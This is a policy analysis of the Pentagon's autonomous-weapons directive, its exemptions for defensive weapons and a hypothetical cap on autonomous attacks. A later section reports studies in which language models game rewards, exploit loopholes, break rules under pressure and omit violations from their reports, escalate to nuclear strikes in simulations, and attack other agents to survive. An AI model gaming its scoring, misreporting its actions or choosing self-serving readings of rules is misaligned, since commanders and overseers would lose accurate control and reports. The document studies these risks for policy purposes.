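Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt from the senior approval, and the boundary between them and autonomous weapons is not always clear. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. It can carry out a whole attack by itself, and Anduril has marketed it as supervised by an operator. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack. The drone could have been an autonomous weapon, but its design and operating procedures reportedly made it semi-autonomous.

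The phrase "specific target group" causes a similar problem. Under the directive, an operator may select a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a certain model. In a Just Security example, a brigade sends a swarm of drones after a formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one at a time, or whether that would mean selecting new targets without an operator.

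### The senior review

An autonomous weapon that is not exempt needs approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries of defense for policy and for research and engineering must both approve it, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the military fields it, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition.

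These officials must verify that the people who command and operate the weapon can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it uses force. They must also verify that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area its operators intended, and that it will stop or prompt for more input if it can't. Other requirements cover the risk to people and objects that are not targets, protection against tampering, realistic testing and a legal review. Substantial changes to the weapon's algorithms, missions or targets require a new review.

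The directive does not ban any type of autonomous weapon or require a person to approve each shot. According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the standard of "appropriate" judgment was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the circumstances. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had been required to go through the review. Either no program had needed it in seven years, or some had received waivers. In practice, the classifications and exemptions had determined how the Pentagon treated every weapon. Outsiders cannot check those decisions. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had been reviewed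 or would be.

### The exemption for crewed ships and bases

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the first version of the directive, exempted supervised autonomous weapons used "for local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". These weapons could defend crewed installations, or crewed vehicles and ships if mounted on board, but could not select people as targets. The Phalanx gun fits this description closely.

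The 2023 version kept most of this wording and added a separate exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels:

| Condition | Crewed ships, vehicles and bases (2012) | Crewed ships, vehicles and bases (2023) | Uncrewed vehicles and vessels (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An operator can stop the weapon | Required | Required | Required |
| Permitted targets | Anything except people | Materiel | Materiel |
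| Limited to local defense | Yes | Yes | No |
| Must intercept an attack | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attack must be time-critical or a saturation attack | Yes | Yes | No |
| Position of the weapon | On board, when defending a vehicle or ship | On board or elsewhere on a network | Not specified |

Both versions also exempt autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some radio jammers. These do not need a supervisor.

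*Operator-supervised* excludes weapons that nobody can call off, such as a drone designed to cut its radio link and then hunt for targets. The 2012 version said "human-supervised", but the change made little difference because the 2023 version defines an operator as a person. The definition requires a weapon designed so that an operator *can* stop it, but does not guarantee that the operator will have enough time or information to do so. If dozens of missiles arrive within a minute, the operator may be able to shut the whole system down but is unlikely to judge each interception.

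The phrase *materiel targets* excludes weapons that select people, such as a sentry gun that fires at soldiers approaching a fence. It still covers weapons that can kill people, because the Pentagon uses "materiel" for the equipment and supplies that armed forces need, including crewed tanks, ships and aircraft. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries, which defend against aircraft and missiles, mistook a British jet and an American one for missiles and shot them down, killing all three people aboard.

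*Intercept* is the most useful of these words for checking a claim of defense. A weapon intercepts something that is already on its way, so there should be a radar track or other record of it. A weapon designed to destroy idle missile launchers would fall outside the exemption for ships and bases because it intercepts nothing, even if its designers expected those launchers to fire eventually. The word also excludes most of the arguments about imminence that governments used over Osirak and Iran.

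The terms *time-critical* and *saturation* narrow the exemption further. The directive does not define them, but they ordinarily refer to attacks that come too fast for people to handle, or with too many weapons at once. In such attacks, waiting for an operator to approve each shot could lead to the loss of a ship.

The 2023 version of the directive loosened one condition for crewed ships and bases by allowing "networked" defense. Under the 2012 text, a weapon defending a ship had to be aboard it. A ship can now rely on an exempt weapon on another vessel, and a base can rely on one located elsewhere. This makes military sense because the best-placed interceptor may not belong to the unit under attack. But the word "local" now limits only what the weapon defends, and the directive sets no maximum distance between the weapon and what it defends.

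### The exemption for drones

A weapon qualifies for the newer exemption if it is operator-supervised, attacks only materiel, and is for "defending operationally deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and/or vessels". The weapon does not have to intercept anything, and no attack has to be under way.

Suppose the Air Force wants a supervised autonomous weapon that finds and destroys mobile air defenses so that American attack drones can get past them. The air defenses are materiel and the drones are operationally deployed, so the Air Force could argue that the weapon is exempt from senior approval because it defends the drones, although air forces normally destroy air defenses at the start of an offensive. The same weapon would need senior approval if it were meant to protect crewed bombers, because it would not be intercepting an attack on them.

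The directive's exemption for drones omits the conditions that apply to ships and bases, and the omission looks deliberate, or at least consistent, because it recurs in the directive's flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs review. The flow chart's question about crewed platforms and installations covers weapons that protect them "against time-critical or saturation attacks", while its question about uncrewed vehicles doesn't mention any kind of attack. This weakens the argument a Pentagon lawyer could make that "defending" already implies a threat, and that the conditions for ships and bases should guide how people read the exemption for drones.

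The directive does not explain this omission. One possible reason is that threats to uncrewed vessels can be slow. In 2022 Iranian ships twice seized American sea drones in the Middle East, and a weapon that only intercepts missiles would not have helped. Sea drones also have no crew to fight off a boarding party. That could justify dropping the words "time-critical or saturation", but a requirement that somebody be attacking or trying to seize the drone would still have covered those cases.

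The Pentagon attached stricter conditions to its exemption for weapons that defend crews than to its exemption for weapons that defend machines. This is odd because the strongest reason for exempting defensive weapons is that people may die while officials or operators deliberate.

### A clarification or a change

The Pentagon presented the 2023 revision as modest. An official quoted by the Department of Defense called it "a clarification, not a major change". Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office worked on the revision, told Breaking Defense that it did not change the approval requirements and that senior officials would still make the final decisions. *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (Kahn, 2023) also concluded that the update clarified the policy without substantially changing it.

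Some of the Pentagon's revisions to its autonomous weapons policy made it stricter. Exempt defensive weapons had been allowed to target anything except people, and the Pentagon limited them to materiel. It also required weapons to finish their attacks within an intended area as well as an intended time, and told its acquisition officials to make sure each decision to exempt a weapon is documented.

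But the description does not fit the exemption for drones. Under the 2012 directive, a supervised weapon that used lethal force to defend an uncrewed boat needed two approvals, each from three senior officials. Under the 2023 directive, it needs neither. Horowitz's statement that senior officials make the final decision is true only of weapons that need their approval.

### What an exempt weapon must still do

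The exemption removes only the senior review. Exempt weapons must still allow appropriate human judgment and pass realistic tests, including tests against an enemy who adapts. Military lawyers must still review them. The people who use them must follow the law of war and their rules of engagement, so a commander cannot use the exemption to excuse an attack on a hospital ship.

These other rules vary in how much they restrict a claim of defense. The law of war protects civilians whether or not an attack is defensive. But the American rules of engagement define an imminent threat loosely, as the strikes in Somalia showed. A weapon that enters service under a broad reading of "defending" could then be used against threats that are "imminent" only in a broad sense.

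The exemption also depends on how the military intends to use a weapon, and commanders must stay within that use. Suppose a ship's gun is exempt because it shoots down missiles. If its captain wanted it to select and fire at small boats waiting near a harbor, the Navy would need senior approval. It would not need that approval if a sailor selected each boat, because the gun would then be semi-autonomous for that purpose.

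The exemption process is weak because the military service that wants a weapon normally makes the first judgment about whether it is exempt, and that service has an interest in avoiding two rounds of review. A working group of Pentagon officials can advise on whether a weapon needs approval, but only when the service asks. The service is supposed to document its decision before development and again before fielding, but the directive does not require it to send that document to the three officials whose review it is skipping. No foreign government or member of the public can check the Pentagon's exemptions against its published data, as the other signatories could with the Soviet Union's claims in the tank dispute.

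An engagement cap would also require exemption decisions much more often. The Pentagon decides whether a type of weapon is exempt before it enters service and has months to do so. Even if it decides wrongly, every later attack is still subject to the law of war. Under a cap, a person or program would have to decide whether each attack was defensive, perhaps within seconds, and an attack wrongly labeled defensive would not be counted. The directive's wording is therefore a useful starting point for a cap, but a cap would need a different procedure.

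### The case for the exemption and its critics

Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, has defended using supervised autonomous weapons for defense in later writing. Navies and armies had used them for decades before the directive, and about thirty countries have them. They exist because some attacks arrive faster than people can respond. The operators are usually close to the weapon, often on the ship or base it protects, so they can physically switch it off if it stops obeying commands. They also have a strong reason to watch it carefully, since they are in danger if it fails.

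This is a good case for exempting the Phalanx. A review of each such weapon by three of the Pentagon's most senior officials would add little, because the military already knows how these guns behave and what they are for. The case is weaker for networked defense, in which the operator may be far from the weapon and unable to shut it off. It is weaker still for a weapon that protects drones, because the operator may be in no danger and may supervise the weapon through a radio link that the enemy is trying to jam.

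Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty against fully autonomous weapons, disputed that supervision makes a weapon safe. In a report published two days before the 2012 directive, it argued that some human supervisors have so little opportunity to intervene that their weapons are effectively unsupervised. It treated automatic missile defenses as a step toward weapons with no human control. In a 2013 review, it welcomed the directive as in effect the first moratorium on lethal fully autonomous weapons, but criticized the policy for being temporary and for allowing officials to waive it.

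Calling the directive a moratorium overstated it, since officials could approve such weapons at any time. The criticism of supervision is stronger. It applies to every exempt weapon, including Phalanx, because the attacks that justify the exemption also leave an operator the least time to decide. For interceptors, this lack of time is tolerable because the other conditions limit the harm. A gun that can fire only at fast objects approaching a ship will rarely hit anything else, even if its operator does nothing. Without those conditions, the operator's judgment is the main safeguard, and Human Rights Watch's objection is hard to answer.

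### The update due in September 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump gave the defense secretary 90 days, until early September, to update the directive (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes this as an instruction to rewrite it. The update was still pending in late July, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published one by early December. The 2023 exemptions remain in force unless the Pentagon has adopted new wording without announcing it.

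Trump did not mention those exemptions in the memorandum, and its general aims could support either broadening or narrowing them. It calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and a broader defensive category would be an easy way to do that, because more weapons would skip the review without anyone having to abolish it. But the memorandum also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor what a system does and correct it when necessary. That requirement would support restoring the missing conditions to the exemption for drones. The Pentagon must also now review the directive every year, so a narrow exemption could become a broad one a year later.

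Some of the pressure for speed concerns defensive weapons. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported in November that the defense secretary wanted to reform the Pentagon's slow approval process for buying and fielding weapons that destroy drones. Many of those weapons would fit even the stricter exemption for ships and bases, because an attacking drone is materiel, is on its way to a target, and may arrive with many others.

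In a letter asking how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from hitting American troops, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that if the Pentagon fielded such weapons too quickly, foreign adversaries might manipulate them to trigger incidents. An allied government might then restrict American access to its bases or airspace. Defensive weapons are an obvious target for such manipulation because they react to what an enemy does. An enemy who learns what a weapon treats as an attack may be able to make it fire, or to make a friendly aircraft look like a threat.

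Others want the directive to cover more. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington research institute, argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include the software that chooses targets and assigns them to drones and missiles. Officials tend to apply the existing definition to the drone or missile itself, although software increasingly makes these decisions. The argument is not about defensive exemptions, but it also applies to networked defenses, in which one program might direct the weapons of several ships and bases. If the Pentagon examined each weapon separately, it could exempt all of them without any senior official reviewing the program that decides when they fire.

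Congress may also intervene. On June 10 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defense bill that would write the existing review process into law, Liang reported. The bill would require autonomous weapons to record the data and logic they used to select targets, and would create a central record of failures and near misses. These records would make it much easier for investigators to check whether an attack had been defensive. The House committee's version would only require the Pentagon to update its own directive, leaving most of the details to the department. Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate provisions would pass.

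### Limits under discussion at the United Nations

Other governments have been discussing limits on autonomous weapons for more than a decade, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In May 2023 a group of government experts meeting under the treaty agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of targets an autonomous weapon can attack and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation.

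"Scale" could include the number of attacks, but the group did not give a figure. It also did not exempt defensive weapons, and had less need to, because the words "when necessary" let each government decide whether to limit a ship's missile defenses at all. A binding limit on the number of attacks would probably revive the demand for an exemption, for the same reason that states insisted on Article 51 in 1945.

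The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed a way to permit missile defenses without using the word "defensive". In 2021 it recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can adequately predict. For the rest, it suggested limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, allowing use only in places without civilians, and restricting duration, area and scale. A gun that shoots down missiles at sea would easily meet the conditions on targets and places. Because the rules ignore purpose, so would some offensive weapons, such as one that attacks warships far from any civilian vessel. But nobody would have to decide whether an attack was defensive. In 1932, delegates in Geneva could not agree on whether tanks and submarines were defensive.

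China's 2022 proposal would also allow most missile defenses. It called for a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, and among the characteristics it listed was that nobody can stop them once they have started. A Phalanx crew can stop the gun, so it would not meet that description. An offensive weapon with an off switch would also fall outside it, however many attacks it made. The proposal relies on supervision even more heavily than the Pentagon's exemption does, because it does not require a supervised weapon to intercept an attack or fire only at equipment.

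In 2023, the United Nations set a goal of concluding a binding treaty by 2026. Just Security reported in July 2026 that governments had made modest progress but had not met the main goals, partly because they still disagreed about how to define the weapons. The experts' mandate ran until the convention's review conference in November 2026. Decisions there require consensus, so any participating government can block a treaty.

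No government is known to have published a numerical engagement cap. The closest rule in the American directive requires a weapon to finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. The commander therefore sets the limit, may choose a different one for each mission, and does not have to make it public.

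## Whether an AI system could misuse a defensive category

In the cases described so far, people decided which attacks to call defensive, but under an engagement cap, software might have to decide. A program could mistake a harmless object for a threat. It could also have learned in training to favor the exempt label because exempt attacks earn a better score. Or, if it works from written rules, it could interpret "defensive" in a way that lets it reach its goal. Fielded weapons have already made the first error, as American Patriot batteries did in 2003. Evidence for the other two comes almost entirely from simulated tasks given to language models, the type of AI behind chatbots.

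### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a ship's defensive system tracks 10,000 objects over several months, and 1 percent of them are hostile. Its classifier, the software that separates hostile objects from harmless ones, flags 95 percent of the hostile objects and 5 percent of the harmless ones. It will raise 95 correct alarms from the 100 hostile objects and 495 false alarms from the 9,900 harmless ones, so only 95 of its 590 alarms, about 16 percent, are correct. The classifier classifies 95 percent of all objects correctly, but most of its alarms are false because harmless objects are so much more common.

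The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of tracks that are hostile. If half the tracks are hostile, as they might be during a mass missile attack, 95 percent of the same classifier's alarms are real. If one track in a thousand is hostile, fewer than 2 percent of its alarms are real. A navy that tested the software only against simulated mass attacks would therefore learn little about how often it would fire wrongly on a routine patrol or during a ceasefire.

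A second sensor helps if its errors have different causes. With the same error rates and fully independent errors, requiring both sensors to agree would raise the share of alarms that are real to about 78 percent. But bad weather or an enemy decoy can fool two sensors at once. On August 4, 1964, the *Maddox* had radar contacts and sonar readings of torpedoes, and both were wrong.

Narrow limits on what a weapon may shoot at also help. Real attacks make up a much larger share of what a gun considers when it considers only fast objects approaching a ship than when a system looks for "threats" among all the boats and aircraft in a busy strait.

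The defensive exemption makes mistakes of this kind more dangerous, even though they aren't misuse. If a weapon fired on every alarm in the example, it would attack 495 harmless objects. A cap of ten attacks an hour would at least interrupt a burst of such errors. With the exemption, none of these attacks would count toward the cap, because the software that made the mistakes would also have labeled the attacks defensive.

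### Predicting an attack by another state

Governments could also use software to predict whether another country is about to attack. Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018), in *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, thought governments would inevitably use machine learning in decisions about going to war. A state that fears an attack could use an algorithm to estimate the likelihood of the attack, the harm it would suffer by waiting, and the harm it would cause by striking unnecessarily.

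They see some benefit in this. Health officials routinely weigh the harm from false alarms against the harm from missed cases, but leaders probably don't do the same before a war. An algorithm could also list its evidence, such as satellite images of troop movements, for other governments to check.

But machine learning needs many past examples to find patterns. There are plenty of cyberattacks to learn from, whereas states have recognized relatively few armed attacks since 1945, and the circumstances differed widely. With so few examples, nobody could measure the algorithm's error rates with much confidence. Governments also move troops toward a border to bluff. The base rate is also very low, since on almost any given day a hostile state does not attack.

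Deeks and colleagues point out that a government that reads the law of self-defense permissively would train its algorithm on different historical cases than a government reluctant to use force. The permissive reading could be built into the software years before a crisis, and the resulting percentage would look like a neutral measurement. Officials might then defer to it, because people tend to trust automated systems even against their own judgment, and because a leader who wrongly overruled a warning would be blamed. Deeks and colleagues write that other governments will not accept the explanation "We went to war because the computer told us to."

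An enemy could also exploit a system that responds automatically by attacking through computers in a third country, so that the victim's software strikes back at the wrong state. One proposal is therefore to limit automatic responses to what is needed to halt the attack until a person can evaluate the situation. This proposal concerns newer systems, in contrast to fixed defenses such as the Phalanx gun.

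*Coding the Law of Armed Conflict* (Deeks, 2020) addresses the related problem of fitting predictions to the rules on how armies fight, with the aim of producing recommendations that reflect the law and that lawyers and commanders can act on. This is more promising where lawyers agree on what a rule requires. They disagree on what makes an attack imminent, so a programmer would have to pick a side before writing any code.

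### When the exempt label scores better

A weapon that estimates the probability *p* that a track is hostile also needs a threshold, the value of *p* above which it fires. Let *Lf* be the loss from attacking a harmless object and *Lm* the loss from missing a real attack. Holding fire has an expected loss of *p* × *Lm*, and firing has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *Lf*. Firing has the lower expected loss when *p* is above *Lf*/(*Lf* + *Lm*). If missing a real attack is four times as bad as attacking a harmless object (*Lf* = 1, *Lm* = 4), the weapon should fire when *p* exceeds 0.2.

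Now suppose developers train the weapon to complete missions under an engagement cap. An attack that it labels defensive does not use up the cap, so it can still make another attack later. If this benefit is worth *b* to its score, the expected cost of firing under the defensive label falls to (1 − *p*) × *Cf* − *b*, and the threshold becomes:

*p\** = (*Cf* − *b*)/(*Cf* + *Cm*)

Raising *b* from 0 to 0.5 halves the threshold, from 0.2 to 0.1. If *b* reaches 1, the threshold is zero, and the weapon would fire whenever it could label the attack defensive.

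A small bias can make a large difference. In the earlier example, an alarm had about a 16 percent chance of being real. A weapon with a threshold of 0.2 would not fire on such an alarm without more evidence. With *b* at only 0.2, the threshold falls to 0.16, and the weapon would fire on every such alarm.

An AI system could misuse the defensive category without anyone intending it. Developers might reward the weapon for destroying targets and subtract points when it uses up the cap on attacks. Human operators who want more attacks than the cap allows have a similar incentive.

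An unbiased system could also have a low threshold. If missing an attack were nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would be 0.1, and a navy could reasonably value a ship and its crew that highly. Testers could check for bias by replaying the same recorded tracks with the cap on and off, and seeing whether the system classifies more of them as hostile when the cap is on.

The closest evidence that training can have this effect comes from research on specification gaming, in which an AI system satisfies the wording of a rule or goal but defeats its purpose. Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model toward whatever behavior earns a higher score. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports gaming by every leading model in a set of eight test environments. In four pairs of open-source models, reinforcement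 learning meant to improve reasoning raised the rate of gaming by 32 to 170 percent. *SpecBench* (2026) describes an experiment in which cheating in just 1 percent of a model's early training examples led to severe gaming once reinforcement learning began.

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such training would lead a model to find legal loopholes. The researchers took 32 real sets of rules whose loopholes authorities had later closed, removed the corrections, and built a simulation around each. The model wrote plans, and a second model estimated the results and scored them. Whenever a plan successfully exploited a loophole, the researchers added a rule against it and continued the training. They never told the model to look for loopholes, but it rediscovered about 61 percent of those the authorities had closed.

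Without the extra training, the same model found about 54 percent when it wrote the same number of plans. Training improved the search, but the model already had much of the ability. The added rules did not end the problem, because they pushed the model toward subtler loopholes. Repairing a defensive exemption one abuse at a time may fail for the same reason.

These results show that a bias like *b* is plausible in a trained weapon, but they don't show how large it would be. Rates of gaming vary widely with the task. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites tests by the research group METR in which leading models gamed 0.7 percent of runs on general tasks and more than 30 percent on research engineering tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which tested models on 21 games, found that a model's behavior in one setting did not predict its behavior in another. A weapon's developers would therefore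 have to measure the bias in their own system.

### Choosing a convenient reading

A system that receives its rules in ordinary language could classify every track correctly and still misapply the exemption. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) gave models a goal that conflicted with an ambiguous request. In one experiment, they told a model to keep as many objects (such as gold rings) as possible while complying with the user, who then asked for "some". A person who asks for some rings almost certainly wants more than one. In 318 of 480 trials, Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, gave the user exactly one object.

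The researchers also asked the models whether the user wanted one object or several. All the larger models answered correctly, so a misunderstanding does not explain why Llama gave one ring. The number of objects the model had, ten or 10,000, also made little difference, as did whether they were cheap or expensive.

In another experiment, the models applied rules of the form "A and B or C", which give different results depending on how the words are grouped. The researchers swapped the payoffs to see whether a model would change its reading to suit them. The stronger models sometimes did. In a card game, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed both readings of a scoring rule and argued for the one worth 90 points instead of 10. But even Claude, which did this most, fell far short of always choosing the reading with the higher payoff. A similar test with tax laws is harder to interpret, because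 many of the models said the government would prefer people to pay less.

A defensive exemption could easily contain the same kind of ambiguity. If it covered "attacks on missiles or boats within ten miles", a system might apply the distance limit to both missiles and boats or only to boats, depending on which reading allowed the attack. But the researchers had explicitly given the models a selfish goal, the stakes were trivial, and nobody corrected the models afterward.

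Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested a situation closer to that of a weapon that has reached its cap. In *Unfinished-Bench*, they had 12 open models act as office agents in simulated organizations and gave them tasks they could not finish without breaking a rule. In one task, a payment lacked a required signature. Nobody was available to approve an exception, so the only way to comply was to stop and report.

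On average across the models, the agents broke a rule written in an internal document in 32.2 percent of runs. The figure rose to 43.6 percent when the researchers told them to keep going until the task was done and sent them back to work if they stopped. Under this pressure, the rate ranged from 1 percent to nearly 90 percent depending on the model. Ignorance of the rule explains very few of the violations under pressure, because the agent had already encountered the rule's text in 98 percent of them.

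Many of the tasks also offered an emergency option for when the normal procedure was blocked. The documents set conditions for using it, which were never met. Using it anyway was the most common violation, making up 52 of the 178 that the researchers had another model classify. One agent noted that the option was for resending payments that a bank had returned, then used it for a payment that no bank had returned. This was closer to a pretextual claim than to an expansive one, because the agent had written down the condition that ruled out what it did.

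The rule's location affected compliance more than the pressure to finish did. When the user stated the same rule in the instructions, agents under pressure broke it in only 8.5 percent of runs. A commander would therefore be wise to state the limits of a defensive exemption in the mission order instead of in a manual.

Other research suggests that models can apply rules too strictly. *From Literal to Liberal* (2025) found that an agent with a $10 budget for flour almost always refused to pay $10.01. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested leading models on an invented law with exceptions to its exceptions, and the models tended to discount valid exemptions. *Blind Refusal* (2026) found that models refuse to help users evade even unjust or absurd rules. A weapon that behaved this way might not fire at a real missile because it had reached its limit.

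These findings are compatible with the loophole experiments. The $10 budget left little room for interpretation, whereas "some" and "emergency" required the model to judge what the words cover. An engagement cap has both a number and a category, so a model could keep its counted attacks to ten and still carry out an eleventh by labeling it defensive.

### How models justified first strikes

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 launched two, but both resulted from a rule that randomly made some moves more extreme than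 the player had chosen. Google's Gemini 3 Flash launched the only deliberate one.

Gemini justified an attack as preemptive in a scenario about the fear of a first strike. Players read in their instructions that their opponent might launch within hours and that failure to act first meant "certain destruction". On the fourth turn, Gemini defended its attack by writing that "the window for preemptive action is closing", which repeats the instructions almost word for word. It also noted that its opponent had been threatening a final strike for three turns and was already using nuclear weapons. The attack was therefore partly a response to actual violence in the game, but Gemini chose an option aimed at the enemy's capital and population centers.

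Claude Sonnet 4 began the same scenario very differently, by sending its forces back to their starting positions. It noted that the intelligence it had was only moderately reliable and wrote that acting on it "could trigger the very nuclear exchange I'm trying to prevent". But it later escalated and won.

Some of the other justifications had nothing to do with an imminent attack. In games between a rising power and a declining one, Payne found that the models always argued for acting before the balance shifted, which is the reasoning behind preventive force. In a contest where it stood to lose mining rights, GPT-5.2 used a tactical nuclear weapon on the last turn because "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

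*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five models in a 2024 simulation study escalated conflicts and that a later study of 12 newer models had similar results. In a survival simulation in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), agents needed energy to stay alive. GPT-4o attacked another agent to take its energy in 83.3 percent of trials, and one message read "Apologies, but I need energy to survive." The rate fell to 16.7 percent when the instructions called the situation a game, and two related models never attacked. These rates equal five in six and one in six, so there may have been very few trials.

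None of these simulations included a limit on attacks with an exemption for defense, so they can't show that a model would misuse such an exemption. They do show how strongly the description of a threat can affect the decision. Gemini accepted the warning it was given, while Claude questioned it. A military that let a model like Gemini classify attacks would be relying on whoever wrote the threat report, and that person could be mistaken, eager to attack, or deceived by an enemy.

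### Which weapons the evidence concerns

The Phalanx gun and similar interceptors run narrow software that reacts to the speed and course of incoming objects. They can misjudge an object, but they don't follow a written rule that they could reinterpret. If engineers set the firing threshold by hand, training can't bias it, although the engineers could still set it too low. Biased training is a concern for weapons that learn when to fire.

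Language models would matter mainly in the software around a weapon, such as a program that plans missions, assigns targets or records the reason for each attack. Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) write in *ARMOR 2025* that researchers are exploring language models for defense work. They tested models on the law of war, the rules of engagement and American military ethics regulations, and found what they call critical gaps.

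The experiments also provide little evidence about the strongest current models. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and Lee and colleagues tested only open models. Newer models might follow rules more faithfully, and *Every Model Cheats* cites one benchmark in which the newest Claude models never gamed the task. But newer models might also be better at finding loopholes. Tests may also understate the problem, because Lee and colleagues found that agents often left violations out of their final reports, and *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports that models' judgments about war change under testing.

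A weapon with simple, reliable software could still depend on a language model to count its attacks. If the model wrote the log that commanders used to calculate how much of the cap remained, it could exempt an attack by describing it as defensive, even if a person had chosen the target and the gun had worked properly.

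## A worked example of a cap on autonomous attacks

Suppose a government adopts the following rule for its armed forces:

> A force may make up to ten autonomous attacks in any hour without new approval from a human commander. Defensive fire does not count toward the ten. Fire is defensive if it responds to a hostile act or hostile intent against the force, its equipment or a designated partner.

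The rule and the figures and tactics in the examples used to test it are all hypothetical. No force is known to have operated under such a cap, so the judgments about what operators would do are based only on reasoning. The definition of defensive fire borrows from the American rules of engagement because drafters tend to reuse wording that officers already know.

Diplomats have come fairly close to proposing a cap. In 2023, a UN expert group called for limits on scale where necessary but gave no figure. In the group's December draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states provisionally agreed to limits on scale that include "the number of engagements" a weapon undertakes autonomously, again without a figure. A later draft left that phrase out. At the group's last session, which began on August 31, 2026, Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)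 asked for the phrase to be restored, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript. The ICRC's delegate pointed out that the draft set no precise limit on area or time either.

A binding international cap is unlikely soon. By September, 76 states supported negotiating a treaty, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). But a November conference required consensus, and Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia rejected the word "negotiate". States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status open. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to both Russian and American opposition. For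 now, a cap would probably have to be a national rule or an agreement among a few governments.

### What counts as one attack

Operators could get around a poorly written cap without using the exemption. If the limit applied to each clock hour, a force could make ten attacks at 1:59 and ten more at 2:00, so the rule covers any 60-minute period. If each unit had its own limit of ten, a commander could split one unit into four and make forty attacks. And if one order to a swarm of drones counted as one attack, ten orders could cover hundreds of targets. The cap should count each target struck as one attack and apply to the whole force.

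Deciding which attacks are autonomous is harder. In September 2026 the UN experts described a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without human intervention, in a way that results in loss of life. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that in a network of sensors, software and launchers, each attack may use a different combination. A separate limit for each weapon system would be very hard to apply to such a network because nobody could fix in advance where one system ended and another began, but a limit on the whole force avoids that problem.

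On the session's last day, the experts' chair also said that the group had considered defining these weapons by their purpose but had not adopted the idea, according to a United Nations transcript. A weapon built for defense is therefore still an autonomous weapon. The chair also distinguished a particular formation that people have selected from a whole category of targets, much as the Pentagon's directive does.

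Under that distinction, an officer who orders an attack on the four radars that a scout saw by the river uses none of the ten. An order to attack any radar of that model uses one for each radar hit. Officers running short would have a reason to describe loose categories as formations, so the log should record which objects a person identified and when.

### How operators could exceed the cap

The easiest way to make more attacks is to read "hostile intent" more loosely. A force might at first treat a missile truck as hostile only when its launcher rises to fire, later when the crew loads it, and later still when it leaves the depot. A lawyer could defend each step, since American forces already accept that an imminent threat need not be immediate. More targets would become exempt without any change to the text of the cap.

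Commanders can also increase the number of exempt strikes by choosing where to patrol. Suppose a force sends twenty drones along the edge of an opponent's air defenses, and its rules treat a lock by a missile-guiding radar as hostile intent. If radars lock on to each drone three times an hour, and the force destroys a radar each time, it makes 20 × 3 = 60 exempt strikes an hour. It can still make its ten counted attacks, for a total of seventy, seven times the limit.

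The force could not keep up that rate for long, because the opponent would soon run out of radars or switch them off. But the cap is meant to control speed. A force would need twelve hours to destroy 120 radars at ten attacks an hour, but only two hours at sixty. The faster rate would give both governments ten fewer hours to try to stop the fighting.

Little of this would require new technology. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) notes that some weapons already in use, including anti-radar weapons, make the final choice of target within limits people set beforehand. The legal argument could also be made, because the Pentagon's exemption for weapons that defend drones does not require those weapons to intercept an attack.

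Treating the drone patrol as defense also requires extending the term from attacks on the missile to attacks on the radar that guides it. An operator could extend it further to the launcher, the truck that reloads it, the command post and the power supply, since they all contribute to attacks. The strikes exempt from the cap would then have much the same targets as an ordinary air campaign.

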